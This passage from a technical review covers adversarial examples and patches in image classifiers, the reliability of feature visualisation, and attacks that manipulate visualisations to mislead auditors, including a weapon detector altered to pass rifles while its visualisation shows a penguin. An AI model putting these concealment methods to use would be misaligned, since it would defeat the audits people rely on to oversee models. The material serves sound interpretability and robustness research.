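Hein and colleagues propose a remedy that resembles adversarial training. Near each out-of-distribution example, they search for the input that the network classifies most confidently, then train the network to be less confident on it. In their tests, this greatly reduced confidence far from the training data and left test error about the same as with standard training.

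### Interference between overlapping features

The fourth explanation concerns how a network stores its features. Suppose that a layer's activations are a sum of feature directions,

$$h = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, with length 1, and $a_i$ says how active it is. A layer with 500 dimensions has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another. Under superposition, which may also cause polysemantic units, a layer represents more features than that, so some directions must overlap. Reading off feature $j$ then gives

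$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_i^\top v_j)$$

The second term is interference. An ordinary picture activates only a small share of the features, so the interference stays small, and the network can learn a threshold that removes most of it.

A threshold protects against chance much better than against an optimiser. Suppose 400 features each overlap a target feature by 0.05, and a picture activates each of them by 0.1. Each then contributes 0.005. If the contributions have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about $0.005 \times \sqrt{400} = 0.1$. A threshold of 0.5 is five times that, so the total will almost never cross it by chance. An attacker who can give all the contributions the same sign gets $400 \times 0.005 = 2.0$. Just over 100 such contributions would be enough to cross the threshold.

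This is the same arithmetic as in the linear explanation, with features in place of pixels. Unlike the linear explanation, it predicts that a network that stores fewer features in the same space should be harder to attack, even if it is just as linear. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage and colleagues, reports this in very small networks. As superposition formed, vulnerability to adversarial examples rose more than threefold and closely followed the number of features per dimension.

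### Changing superposition and robustness in turn

That correlation might have run either way, so Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, intervened on each side. Their toy model squeezes 100 input features into 20 dimensions and tries to recover them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Each input feature is zero with some probability, called the sparsity. When features are rarely present together, overlap does little harm, so the model packs in more of them. The experimenter can therefore control superposition by changing the sparsity. Superposition can also be measured, because the sum of the squared weights in $W$ is roughly the number of features the model has learned, and dividing by 20 gives the features per dimension.

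Gorton and Lewis trained 30 models, varying how often features were present from always to 10% of the time. They attacked each model with a change of up to 10% of the average input's length. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the model stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Making features rarer changes the data as well as the superposition. They argue that the change in data should make the models less vulnerable, since sparser inputs leave fewer units active for an attacker to use.

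To test the other direction, whether training against attacks changes superposition, Gorton and Lewis trained the models on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these models had fewer features per dimension and were harder to attack. They were also more robust than other models with the same amount of superposition, so the amount can't be the only factor. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of overlapping features are easier to attack than others.

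In a real network, nobody knows the full list of features, and there is no established way to increase or decrease superposition. Gorton and Lewis could therefore test only whether robustness affects superposition in ResNet18, a small convolutional network. They compared an ordinary version with versions adversarially trained against attacks of three sizes, and used a sparse autoencoder to estimate the amount of superposition indirectly.

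A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations $h$ as a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$a = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + c$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a candidate feature direction, and training adjusts the parameters to bring $\hat{h}$ close to $h$. Gorton and Lewis used dictionaries with eight times as many entries as the layer had dimensions, and set $k$ to 8, 16 or 32. At each value of $k$, the activations of the more robust networks were easier to reconstruct.

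They interpret this as less superposition and say they can't think of another change that would lower the reconstruction error. But adversarial training might also leave fewer features active in each picture. A few entries would then describe the activations better, even if the directions overlapped as much as before.

A second measurement counted active dictionary entries in clean and attacked pictures. In the last stage of ResNet18, a clean picture activated 126 entries on average. A picture altered by projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small steps and stays within a size limit, activated 351. This increase is consistent with interference, but the one-step fast gradient sign method raised the count only to 128. The measurement also did not include random noise of the same size, which would have shown whether unfamiliar inputs in general activate more entries.

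### Predicting attacks from the overlaps

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a toy classifier. Its input contains separate evidence for each of $k$ classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. The network must pass all of it through $m$ dimensions. Because the rule is known, the experimenters can check whether an attack has changed the correct answer or only the network's output.

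For a network of this kind, the change that best moves the output from class $j$ to class $t$ is

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_t - w_j)$$

where $W_e$ maps the input to the $m$ dimensions and $w_t$ is the direction from which the network reads class $t$. If the class directions overlap, this change also alters the evidence for classes that have nothing to do with either. Attacks found by projected gradient descent matched the formula closely, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, where random directions give 0. But the network is linear, and in a linear network the formula is simply the gradient of the difference between the two logits. An attack that follows gradients should come close to it whether or not superposition is the cause.

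The interventions are more informative. With as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack was 98.7% for two classes, 75.8% for four, 31.0% for six and 11.1% for eight. The number of classes alone doesn't explain the drop, since a network with five dimensions and ten classes was still 87.2% accurate under attack.

The toy classifier may also explain why attacks transfer between models. When the inputs were uncorrelated, each training run arranged the class directions differently, and 5% of attacks transferred from one run to another. The transfer rate was 33% when inputs were correlated in pairs and 98% when the correlations fixed the whole arrangement.

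Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they used the overlaps between class directions to predict how it would affect the eight classes other than the original class and the one the attack led to. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome, and the models' accuracy under attacks that change each pixel value by at most 2/255.

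| Dimensions for 10 classes | Mean overlap | Correlation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

A ResNet-50 with two dimensions reached 94.5% accuracy on clean pictures and still had a correlation of 0.80, so low clean accuracy doesn't explain the high correlation in the first row. The correlation can also be high without an explicit narrow layer. When stronger weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions a transformer used from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

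The last column is harder for the interference account to explain. Reducing the overlap made attacks fail in the toy classifier, but reducing it from 0.61 to 0.12 in the transformers barely helped. Of the pictures the transformers classified correctly without an attack, the share they still classified correctly under attack even fell, from about 20% to 15%. Stevinson and colleagues cite the flat column as evidence that the vulnerability isn't a side effect of reduced capacity. It also shows that overlap between the class directions isn't what made these transformers vulnerable. The cause might be interference in earlier layers or something else.

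They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary, and the toy results support this. In real image classifiers, the overlaps predict which other classes an attack will disturb, but this doesn't explain why the attack works.

### From small perturbations to patches

A universal perturbation is a faint pattern that changes the classification of most images it is added to. It is a useful intermediate case because it is as subtle as an ordinary adversarial example but, like a universal patch, can't depend on the details of a single image.

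Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the network's output comes from the pattern and how much from the photograph. They computed the logits for each alone and for the two added together, then correlated each one's logits with those of the sum across all 1,000 classes. As a check, they first added pairs of ordinary photographs. When the network gave the mixture the label of one of the two photographs, that photograph had the higher correlation in 96% of cases.

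Zhang and colleagues then made a universal perturbation for "sea lion" that changed no pixel value by more than 10 out of 255. When they added it to a photograph, the logits followed those of the perturbation alone and had almost no correlation with those of the photograph. They conclude that the perturbation carries features of the class, while the photograph acts like noise. Perturbations made for a single photograph instead behaved like noise on their own, and formed features of the target class only in combination with that photograph.

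In a further test, universal perturbations made using photographs from other collections worked almost as well as those made using ImageNet's, as one would expect if the photographs serve only as a background.

A universal perturbation therefore fits the definition of a non-target trigger better than an ordinary adversarial example does. A universal patch also has to work across many images, so it probably carries class features of its own. Zhang and colleagues didn't test patches, which replace pixels instead of adding to them, but the same comparison would work with a patch on a plain background.

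The origin of those features is less clear. The sea lion perturbations contained patterns that looked a little like sea lions, which suggests that the features are predictive. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) cites work by Jetley and colleagues, who found that networks are vulnerable along the same directions in image space that they use to classify accurately.

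On the other hand, triggers that exploit features every network learns from the data should work on every network. The sea lion perturbations produced "sea lion" in 50% to 83% of pictures on the network they were made for, but in at most 1.7% on networks from a different family. Between the closely related VGG-16 and VGG-19, the rates were 14% and 45%. This fits interference better, since different networks may arrange the same features differently. It isn't decisive, because the objective didn't reward transfer. A search over several networks at once, like the one Brown and colleagues used for their toaster patch, should favour features that the networks share.

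There is direct evidence that interference can produce a visible trigger, though only in a tiny network. In *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*, Wilkinson and Anley trained a classifier of handwritten digits with two branches. One branch classified directly from 128 features, and the other first compressed them into two dimensions. On ordinary digits, the direct branch was 95.8% accurate and the compressed branch 94.3%. In the compressed branch, the directions for 5 lay between those for 3 and 0. When they drew a 3 and a 0 on top of each other by hand, in pure black and white, the compressed branch classified the image as a 5, while the direct branch favoured 3.

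The overlaid digits are a visible, describable trigger for a class that isn't in the picture, and the direct branch shows that the compression is responsible. But ten classes in two dimensions is extreme crowding, and Wilkinson and Anley leave attacking a large model this way to future work.

A patch can activate a few features very strongly, so it doesn't need to combine many tiny contributions as a small perturbation does. If each feature overlaps the target by 0.05, four features activated by 10 give the same total of 2.0 as 400 activated by 0.1. Yu and colleagues found such large activations under successful patches, and limiting them removed most of the effect. The linear explanation can accommodate this too. A 50-by-50 patch controls only 7,500 values, but it can change each by 0.5 or more. With weights of 0.01, that adds up to 37.5, compared with 5.9 for the faint change to the whole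 picture. But these effects are no longer small, and there is little reason to expect the network to be linear over such a large range.

Extrapolation is also consistent with the large activations, which are far outside the range that ordinary pictures produce. Doan and colleagues' flower patches are a partial counterexample because they look like ordinary flowers, though they may still produce unusual features inside the network.

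Ilyas and colleagues divide predictive features into robust and non-robust ones, and which features count as robust depends on what changes to the image are allowed. If patches are allowed, even features that people rely on can become non-robust, because a sticker can show a wheel or cover one up. The general idea still holds, but patches need not use patterns that people can't see.

### Results that would separate the explanations

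Several of these accounts can be true together. Gorton and Lewis reinterpret the mislabelled-data experiment, proposing that the altered pictures teach a new network about the target class because attacks activate interfering combinations of useful features. Repeating the experiment with patches would therefore not decide between predictive features and interference, although a clear failure would count against predictive features. It would also need many different patches per class, because a new network could memorise a single one.

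The linear explanation is the easiest to test on patches. If it holds, a patch computed in one gradient step should work nearly as well as one refined over thousands of steps. To test the extrapolation explanation, one could train a network to have low confidence far from its training data, as Hein and colleagues did, and then optimise new patches against it. If extrapolation is the main cause, these patches should need to be much larger than those for an ordinary network.

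Testing the interference explanation requires changing how crowded a network's features are while keeping its data and clean accuracy fixed, then measuring the smallest patch that works. The experiments on transformers with narrow layers come closest to this test, and accuracy under small perturbations hardly changed in them. A stronger test would also control crowding in the earlier layers.

The most direct way to compare these explanations would be to examine which features a toaster patch activates. If the patch works through predictive features, it should activate many of the same ones as photographs of toasters. If it works through interference, it should activate unrelated features whose directions overlap with the toaster direction. If it works through extrapolation, it should drive features to levels that no training picture reaches. Sparse autoencoders could in principle identify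 these features, but they learn their dictionaries from ordinary pictures and may represent a patch poorly. Running the same analysis on random stickers of the same size would show how much of the result comes from this poor representation.

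## Feature visualisation and its reliability

Researchers have to know what a classifier's features respond to before they can tell whether a toaster patch activates the same ones as a toaster. They often use feature visualisation, also called activation maximisation, which produced the images of cat eyes and car fronts for unit 4e:55.

### Gradient ascent on the pixels

Let $f(x)$ be the unit's activation for an image $x$ with $d$ pixel values. The method searches for

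$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in [0,1]^d} f(x)$$

while the network's weights stay fixed. It starts from random noise. At each step, the program computes the gradient $\nabla f(x)$, which gives the effect of a small change in each pixel value on the activation. It then changes all the values slightly in the direction that raises the activation,

$$x \leftarrow x + \epsilon\, \nabla f(x)$$

and repeats. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, used 2,560 steps for most of their images. Different starting noise can lead to different results, because the search only finds an image that no small change would improve.

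The function $f$ can be the activation of one neuron, the average activation of a channel, or a class's logit or probability. Olah and colleagues got better images from logits than from probabilities. One possible reason is that the search can raise a class's probability by lowering other classes' logits, without adding anything that belongs to the class.

### Why the result is noise, and what reduces it

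Without further constraints, gradient ascent mostly produces noise that strongly activates the unit but shows nothing recognisable, because the objective has no term for resemblance to a photograph. Nguyen and colleagues found this when they used gradient ascent to make fooling images.

*Feature Visualization* partly explains the fine grain of the noise. Many networks contain strided convolutions, which move their window by more than one position at a time. Some pixels therefore fall into more windows than their neighbours and receive larger gradients. This creates a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, and each optimisation step adds some of it to the image.

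A frequency penalty discourages this pattern directly. One version maximises

$$f(x) - \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} (x_i - x_j)^2$$

where the sum runs over pairs of neighbouring pixels and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect. Both also weaken real edges, which a unit may need.

With random transformations, the program shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly at random before each step, and computes the gradient for the transformed version. Olah and colleagues used shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and size changes of up to 5%. Noise that works only when exactly aligned with the pixel grid loses its effect under these changes, much as Gu and colleagues' fixed-position patches did when moved by one pixel. Patterns that still work after the changes build up over many steps.

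A generative prior restricts the search to images that a generator, a second network trained on photographs, can produce. Doan and colleagues restricted their search for flower patches in this way. This method gives the most realistic images, but makes it unclear which parts come from the unit and which from the generator. If the generator tends to draw grass under dogs, the visualisation of a unit for dogs' ears may include grass.

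The choice of constraint partly determines what a feature visualisation looks like. Weak constraints allow patterns that never occur in photographs, while strong ones bring back the misleading correlations that photographs contain.

### How it differs from making a patch

Brown and colleagues' search for a patch also uses random transformations, but the patch has to make the target class outscore all others in many different scenes. A visualisation of the toaster logit fills the whole image, so it doesn't have to compete with other objects. It succeeds if it raises the toaster logit to 12, even if it also raises the kettle logit to 13. A patch with the same effect would fail because the classifier would label the image "kettle". Lowering the banana logit can also help a patch, but it doesn't help a visualisation of the toaster logit. A visualisation shrunk to the size of a sticker may therefore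 fail as a patch, and a working patch may not show what the toaster features respond to most.

### What one image establishes

A successful visualisation shows that at least one input strongly activates a unit, which anyone with the network can check by running the image through it. But the image may have little to do with what usually activates the unit. Suppose a unit's activation reaches 10 for hummingbird feeders in photographs and 40 for a red and yellow grid that appears in no photograph. A search for the input with the highest activation will tend to find the grid, and a researcher who sees only the grid won't learn that the unit responds to feeders.

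Olah and colleagues argue that optimisation has an advantage over looking through photographs because it separates what causes a unit to activate from what merely accompanies the cause. A single optimised image can still mislead, as one of their own examples shows. Their visualisation of a unit in an early-middle layer of GoogLeNet contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. When they optimised several images together, favouring differences between them, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the unit seemed to respond mostly to fur.

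The photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed this, and one showed a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur. The spoon may be a natural non-target trigger for a dog class. One drawback of rewarding difference is that it can introduce unrelated details, including eyes.

### Whether visualisations help people predict a unit

If a visualisation explains a unit, people who have seen it should be able to predict what activates the unit. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on GoogLeNet in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants saw reference images for a channel and then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. The references were either synthetic images made with the method from *Feature Visualization* or the photographs with the most extreme activations. The first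 experiment had 10 participants and the second 23.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested the claim about causes more directly. They made two copies of a strongly activating photograph, each with a grey or coloured square of 90 by 90 pixels covering a different part. One square lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation, which should be easy for someone who knows which part of the picture matters. The study recruited 50 participants online for each type of reference.

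The table shows the share of correct answers. Guessing would give 50%.

| Test | Synthetic references | Natural references | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs, first experiment | 82% | 92% | Close to 50% |
| New photographs, second experiment, 9 strongest and 9 weakest | 72% | 91% | – |
| New photographs, second experiment, 1 strongest | About 65% | 73% | – |
| Covered photographs | About 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

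Synthetic images therefore carry information, but photographs carried more in one task and about as much in the other. Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between experts and lay people, or between channels picked for their clear visualisations and channels picked at random. In the covering task, always choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden was correct 63% of the time, so the synthetic images improved on a rule that ignores the unit by only a few percentage points.

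Natural references had an advantage in the first task because the images participants had to judge were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues accept this because people mainly want to explain how networks handle natural inputs. However, it limits what the experiments show about non-target triggers, since neither asked participants to predict the response to a sticker or an optimised pattern. The covering task also used squares of only one size, which may have been too crude to isolate the cause.

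Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the photograph task to nine networks and 767 units. Natural references gave about 80% correct answers and beat synthetic ones in every network tested with both. They left out synthetic images for the vision transformers because they found no generally accepted method for producing them. Adversarial training made the synthetic images of a ResNet-50 more helpful, but still less helpful than photographs.

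They also made the task slightly harder for two ResNet-50 networks, one of them from a CLIP model. Participants judged photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation and the corresponding low percentile, instead of the most extreme ones. Scores fell nearly to chance with synthetic references and also fell sharply with natural ones. Both kinds of reference come from the extreme end of a unit's range, and people can evidently learn little from them about the rest of it, as with CLIP's unit for East Africa.

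### A network built to mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether someone could change a unit's visualisation without changing its response to photographs. Their "fooling circuit" is a small group of extra units. Let $F$ be the activation of a unit for feathers, $D$ that of a unit for doughnuts, and $E$ the output of a classifier that gives 1 for photographs and 0 for images produced during a visualisation. With a large constant $k$, the circuit amounts to

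$$B = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE), \qquad C = \mathrm{ReLU}(F - k(1 - E)), \qquad A = B + C$$

For a photograph, $E = 1$, so $B$ is zero and $A$ equals $F$. During a visualisation, $E = 0$, so $C$ is zero and $A$ equals $D$. Unit $A$ therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a doughnut. Photographs and visualisations are easy to tell apart because the search that produces a visualisation starts from noise and never passes through anything like a photograph. The classifier that separates them was correct on 99.49% of test images.

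Geirhos and colleagues replaced every unit in the last layer of GoogLeNet in this way, and accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make the visualisations show a picture of their choice, such as the Mona Lisa.

The other method needs no classifier. Synthetic images usually activate units far more strongly than photographs do, so the method adds units with a threshold that no training photograph reached. These units stay inactive on photographs but dominate the search for a visualisation once activations get high. In one layer of a ResNet-50, they made all 512 visualisations nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

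### Different paths through an ordinary network

In the next experiment, Geirhos and colleagues used an unmodified GoogLeNet. They visualised the class units in its last layer, then compared how the earlier layers responded to these images and to photographs. If the visualisation for "cat" reflects how the network recognises cats, it should activate many of the same units in the earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

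For each layer, they computed the rank correlation between the activations for two images. They scaled it as

$$s = \frac{\rho_{\text{visualisation, same class}} - \rho_{\text{different classes}}}{\rho_{\text{same class}} - \rho_{\text{different classes}}}$$

where the last two correlations compare photographs with photographs. A score of 1 means that a cat visualisation resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble one another. A score of 0 means that it resembles them no more than a photograph of a pizza does. Through about the first two thirds of the layers, the score stayed near 0, and it rose only in the last third.

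Low scores in the earliest layers are unsurprising because a synthetic image has unusual colours and edges. The low scores in the middle layers, which contain units for parts of objects, are better evidence of a problem. But the measure compares whole layers, including units that respond to a photograph's background and contribute little to the class. A visualisation could activate the few units that matter for "cat" and still score low. Weighting each unit by its contribution to the cat logit would test this. The result also comes from one network and one visualisation method, so it can't show that all visualisations follow different paths.

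### What a maximum cannot tell

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit that a better search algorithm cannot remove. In their setup, a user receives a perfect visualisation, consisting of the images with the highest and lowest activation, $x_{\max}$ and $x_{\min}$, and their activations, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. The user must then predict $f(x)$ for other images.

A user who guesses the midpoint, $(f_{\max} + f_{\min})/2$, for every image is never wrong by more than half the range. By the theorem, no other rule can guarantee a smaller error if the user knows only that $f$ is a neural network, even one trained in the usual way to minimise its errors. For any unit, there is another possible unit with the same visualisation for which the rule's largest error is at least half the range. The user can't even reliably tell whether an image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

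Even if a user knows that a unit is linear, feature visualisation may not show how strongly the unit responds to a given input. For example, let $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, where both inputs are between 0 and 1 and the weights are positive and add up to 1. The maximum is always 1, at $(1, 1)$, and the minimum is always 0, at $(0, 0)$, so the visualisation is the same whatever the weights are. But the activation at $(1, 0)$ is $w_1$, which may be 0.1 or 0.9.

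Users can predict activation from a visualisation under much stronger assumptions. If activation is a linear function of a single input, its values at the two ends of the input range fully determine it. If the user knows that activation changes only slowly between similar images, they can at least use the visualisation to tell whether an image's activation is closer to the minimum or the maximum.

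The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees over all possible images, not only photographs. It also assumes the user has no other information, such as the network's weights or example photographs. It is therefore compatible with the human experiments, in which people did better than chance.

### Changing the visualisation by fine-tuning

An auditor could discover a fooling circuit by inspecting the network's architecture. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, avoid extra parts and change only the weights. They fine-tune the network so that, in the region the search passes through, the gradient points towards a chosen target image $q^t$:

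$$\nabla f(q) = \gamma\,(q^t - q)$$

Here $q$ is the current image (or a set of numbers that encodes it) and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. Each step of gradient ascent then covers a fixed fraction $\epsilon\gamma$ of the remaining distance. If the fraction is 10%, about 0.5% of the distance is left after 50 steps. A second term in the training objective keeps the activations for photographs close to their original values. The proof covers only plain gradient ascent, but the attack also worked in experiments with random transformations.

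Bareeva and colleagues altered a ResNet-50 so that its visualisation for "wolf spider" looked more like a picture of a Dalmatian with a tennis ball. The visualisation's CLIP similarity to the picture rose from 0.53 to 0.69, while the network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%. The new images had a Dalmatian's eyes and fur and the green of the ball, but didn't reproduce the picture's layout. Raising the similarity to 0.72 lowered accuracy to 71.5%.

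Bareeva and colleagues trained a CLIP-based weapon detector to label assault rifles as harmless, then used the attack to make the visualisation of its rifle feature look like a penguin. The visualisation's similarity to the target rose from 0.60 to 0.88, but the feature still separated rifles from other images as well as before. An auditor who relied on the visualisation alone would have missed the rifle feature.

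Bareeva and colleagues recommend checking which photographs most activate a feature. This would have exposed the deception, because the 100 photographs that most activated the rifle feature were largely the same before and after the attack, and none showed a penguin.

*From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky, 2024) describes an attack called ProxPulse that defeats feature visualisation by changing both the images synthesised to activate a channel and the dataset images that activate it most. The attack fine-tunes a layer so that all its channels respond strongly to a few target photographs and to every image within a small distance of them. Another term in the training loss keeps the network's final outputs close to those of the original network.

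In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, the synthetic images for different channels became almost the same, with an average CLIP similarity of 0.98. The photographs that most activated each channel also changed, and most channels came to share them. Accuracy fell from 56.5% to 56.0%. The order in which photographs activated a channel stayed fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.75. In the layer below, however, the correlation was −0.28, so those channels now responded differently to the photographs, and a changed visualisation partly reflected a real change in the channel.

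Even in the last layer, the channels do respond most strongly to the target photographs, so the new images are not false. ProxPulse in effect plants a trigger, as a backdoor attack does. The mistake is to assume that a channel's strongest response is typical of it.

Visual circuits partly resist ProxPulse. A visual circuit is the part of the network that contributes most to a chosen channel, found by scoring the weights that lead to the channel and removing those with low scores. After the attack, the circuit for one AlexNet channel still contained at least half of its main channels in each earlier layer, and the visualisations of most of these had changed little. When Nanfack and colleagues kept only 30% of the weights, the chosen channel's visualisation again looked roughly as it had before the attack.

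They then designed another attack, CircuitBreaker, which also lowers the scores of the most important weights. It changed the circuits substantially and left accuracy about the same, but worked less well on several circuits at once. Circuits are therefore harder to manipulate than single visualisations only when the attack doesn't target them.

### Whether the attacks matter for ordinary networks

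A defender of feature visualisation can reply that misleading results from manipulated networks don't show that the method misleads on ordinary ones. Geirhos and colleagues concede that such tampering may rarely be plausible, and present it as a proof of concept. Researchers who trained their own network have no reason to suspect that it was tampered with.

The reply is right about the attacks, but it doesn't address the human experiments or the comparison of paths, which used untampered networks. The attacks also exploit a large gap, already present in ordinary networks, between the activations for photographs and those for synthetic images. Still, the evidence from ordinary networks mostly shows that visualisations are weak guides to a unit's behaviour, not that they regularly point to the wrong cause. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses rather than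 confirm them, and combining them with other methods, which fits the evidence. Auditors of someone else's network face an added risk, because the supplier may have a motive to hide something.

How well a feature visualisation explains the network matters less when the aim is to find non-target triggers. An image that activates a toaster feature by an unusual path is a poor explanation of how the network recognises toasters, but it may still be a trigger. Researchers can easily measure its effect and test whether the effect persists when the image is pasted into a kitchen scene.

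## Finding triggers that a person can describe

A feature visualisation may suggest that an everyday object supports an unrelated class. To test this with a copy/paste attack, a researcher names the object, pastes an ordinary photograph of it into pictures of another class, and counts how often the prediction changes to the expected class. For example, someone who thinks that chrome supports "toaster" could paste a car bumper into photographs of bananas. If the predictions stay the same, the interpretation was wrong or the effect is too weak to matter.

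The photograph has to be ordinary because an optimised image may work through details that nobody notices. A synthetic patch with coloured balls could work because of the balls or because of a fine pattern in its pixels. If an ordinary photograph of coloured balls also works, the balls are probably responsible.

### Activation atlases and the baseball

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, found early examples with a map of the activations that occur together in InceptionV1. They ran a million training photographs through the network and recorded one activation vector from each, at a random position in a chosen layer. They used the UMAP algorithm to arrange the vectors in two dimensions, with similar ones close together. They then divided this map into a grid, averaged the vectors in each cell, and synthesised an image for each average.

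For an average vector $v$, the search looks for an image whose activation vector $h$ maximises

$$\frac{(h \cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\|h\|\,\|v\|)^{n}}$$

This is the ordinary objective, $h \cdot v$, multiplied by the $n$th power of the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A larger $n$ makes the direction of $h$ matter more and its length less.

Each cell also gets a label, the class that its activations support most. The contribution of a vector $h$ to the logit $z_c$ is estimated as

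$$h \cdot \nabla_h z_c$$

which treats the rest of the network as linear. The estimate is good in the last layer before the logits and rougher in earlier ones.

To compare two classes, Carter and colleagues plotted activations by how much more each contributed to one class's logit than to the other's. In the plot for "grey whale" and "great white shark", one synthetic image on the shark side seemed to fit the red stitching on a baseball as well as a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. The matching activations in the last layer supported several kinds of ball, with "baseball" first. So the researchers pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale. A small baseball changed the top class to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball".

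Made-up logits show how size can have this effect. Suppose the classifier gives the whale picture logits of 10 for "grey whale", 8 for "great white shark" and 0 for "baseball". The shark logit is high because whales and sharks both have grey skin and appear in water. Adding a small ball raises the shark logit by 3 and the baseball logit by 8, so "great white shark" is highest at 11. A ball with twice the effect raises them by 6 and 16, so "baseball" is highest at 16, ahead of "great white shark" at 14. Only "baseball" is correct for part of the picture, since there is no shark in it.

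Two other comparisons produced attacks of the same kind. One feature that separated "scuba diver" from "snorkel" looked round, shiny and metallic, and most strongly supported "steam locomotive". The network was apparently using its locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks. Noodles separated "wok" from "frying pan", though pasting them into an image worked less well. Carter and colleagues suspect that the training set has more woks with noodles in them, which would make the noodles a companion object like the hummingbird feeder. The baseball can't be explained that way, because sharks and baseballs rarely appear together and only look alike in a few details.

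Carter and colleagues then tested ten patches for each comparison on 1,000 training photographs of the original class. The patches produced the intended class in about 2 in 5 photographs, or about 1 in 2 when they chose the best corner and size for the patch. These rates cover all the patches together, so the baseball's own rate could differ. They compared each attack with a patch of random noise to check that it did more than hide the whale. They acknowledge that pixel-optimised patches are far more reliable, that not every class comparison reveals such a trigger, and that they tested only one network.

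### From a bee to a fly

The atlas can only show activations that occur in the photographs used to build it. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, look for triggers by optimisation instead, but they want images that people can describe. They therefore leave the pixels alone and change the internal activations of BigGAN, a network that generates pictures. Their search for the change $\delta$ is

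$$\arg\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Big[L\big(C(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\,y\big) + L_{\text{reg}}\big(A(x,\delta,t,l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $A$ generates a patch from the altered activations, transforms it by $t$ and inserts it into photograph $x$ at location $l$. $C$ is the classifier under attack, and $L$ is its cross-entropy loss for the target class $y$. The term $L_{\text{reg}}$ penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, as in feature visualisation. The objective is nearly the same as the one Brown and colleagues used for their toaster patch, but the generator makes coherent shapes much more likely.

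Optional terms disguise the patch by rewarding it for looking realistic and like one particular class, and penalising it for looking like the target. The disguise doesn't always work. One patch for "pufferfish" clearly depicts a crane, but its colours and patterning also resemble a pufferfish, and these may be what remains visible when the patch is small.

The patches covered a sixteenth of each picture shown to a ResNet-50 classifier. As a baseline, Casper and colleagues pasted in ordinary pictures of the target class at the same size, which produced an average target confidence of only 0.24%. In a physical test, they made 100 disguised patches, printed the ten that had worked best on screen, and photographed each beside nine objects. Target confidence averaged 31% but varied widely, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points.

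An ordinary pixel-optimised patch, made to get the classifier to label bees as flies, showed high-frequency patterns and no recognisable object. A patch made with the generator for the same purpose showed coloured circles, which suggested that the classifier would label a bee together with colourful balls as a fly. A traffic light is an everyday object with coloured circles, and pasting one into one photograph moved the classifier from 55% for "bee" to 97% for "fly".

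That result supports the interpretation, but the confidences don't show whether the traffic light raised the fly logit or lowered the bee logit, so the result may not meet the strength condition for non-target triggering.

The trigger also seems to depend on the class of the original image. A patch optimised on bee photographs only has to supply what separates a fly from a bee, since the two already share wings and legs. When Casper and colleagues optimised patches to make the classifier label traffic lights as flies, the patches looked different. They also visualised the fly logit directly, which cannot take the surrounding image into account, and found little that resembled a traffic light. Likewise, their method suggested that adding a blue object would make the classifier label an Indian elephant as an African one, but the logit visualisations showed no extra blue.

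It is less clear how often the traffic light works. Casper and colleagues tried up to ten pictures of objects for each successful attack, and they illustrate the attack with the six photographs, out of 50, in which confidence in the target class rose most. These six show that the effect exists, but an average over all 50 would be a better measure of its size.

### Searching a quarter of a million pictures

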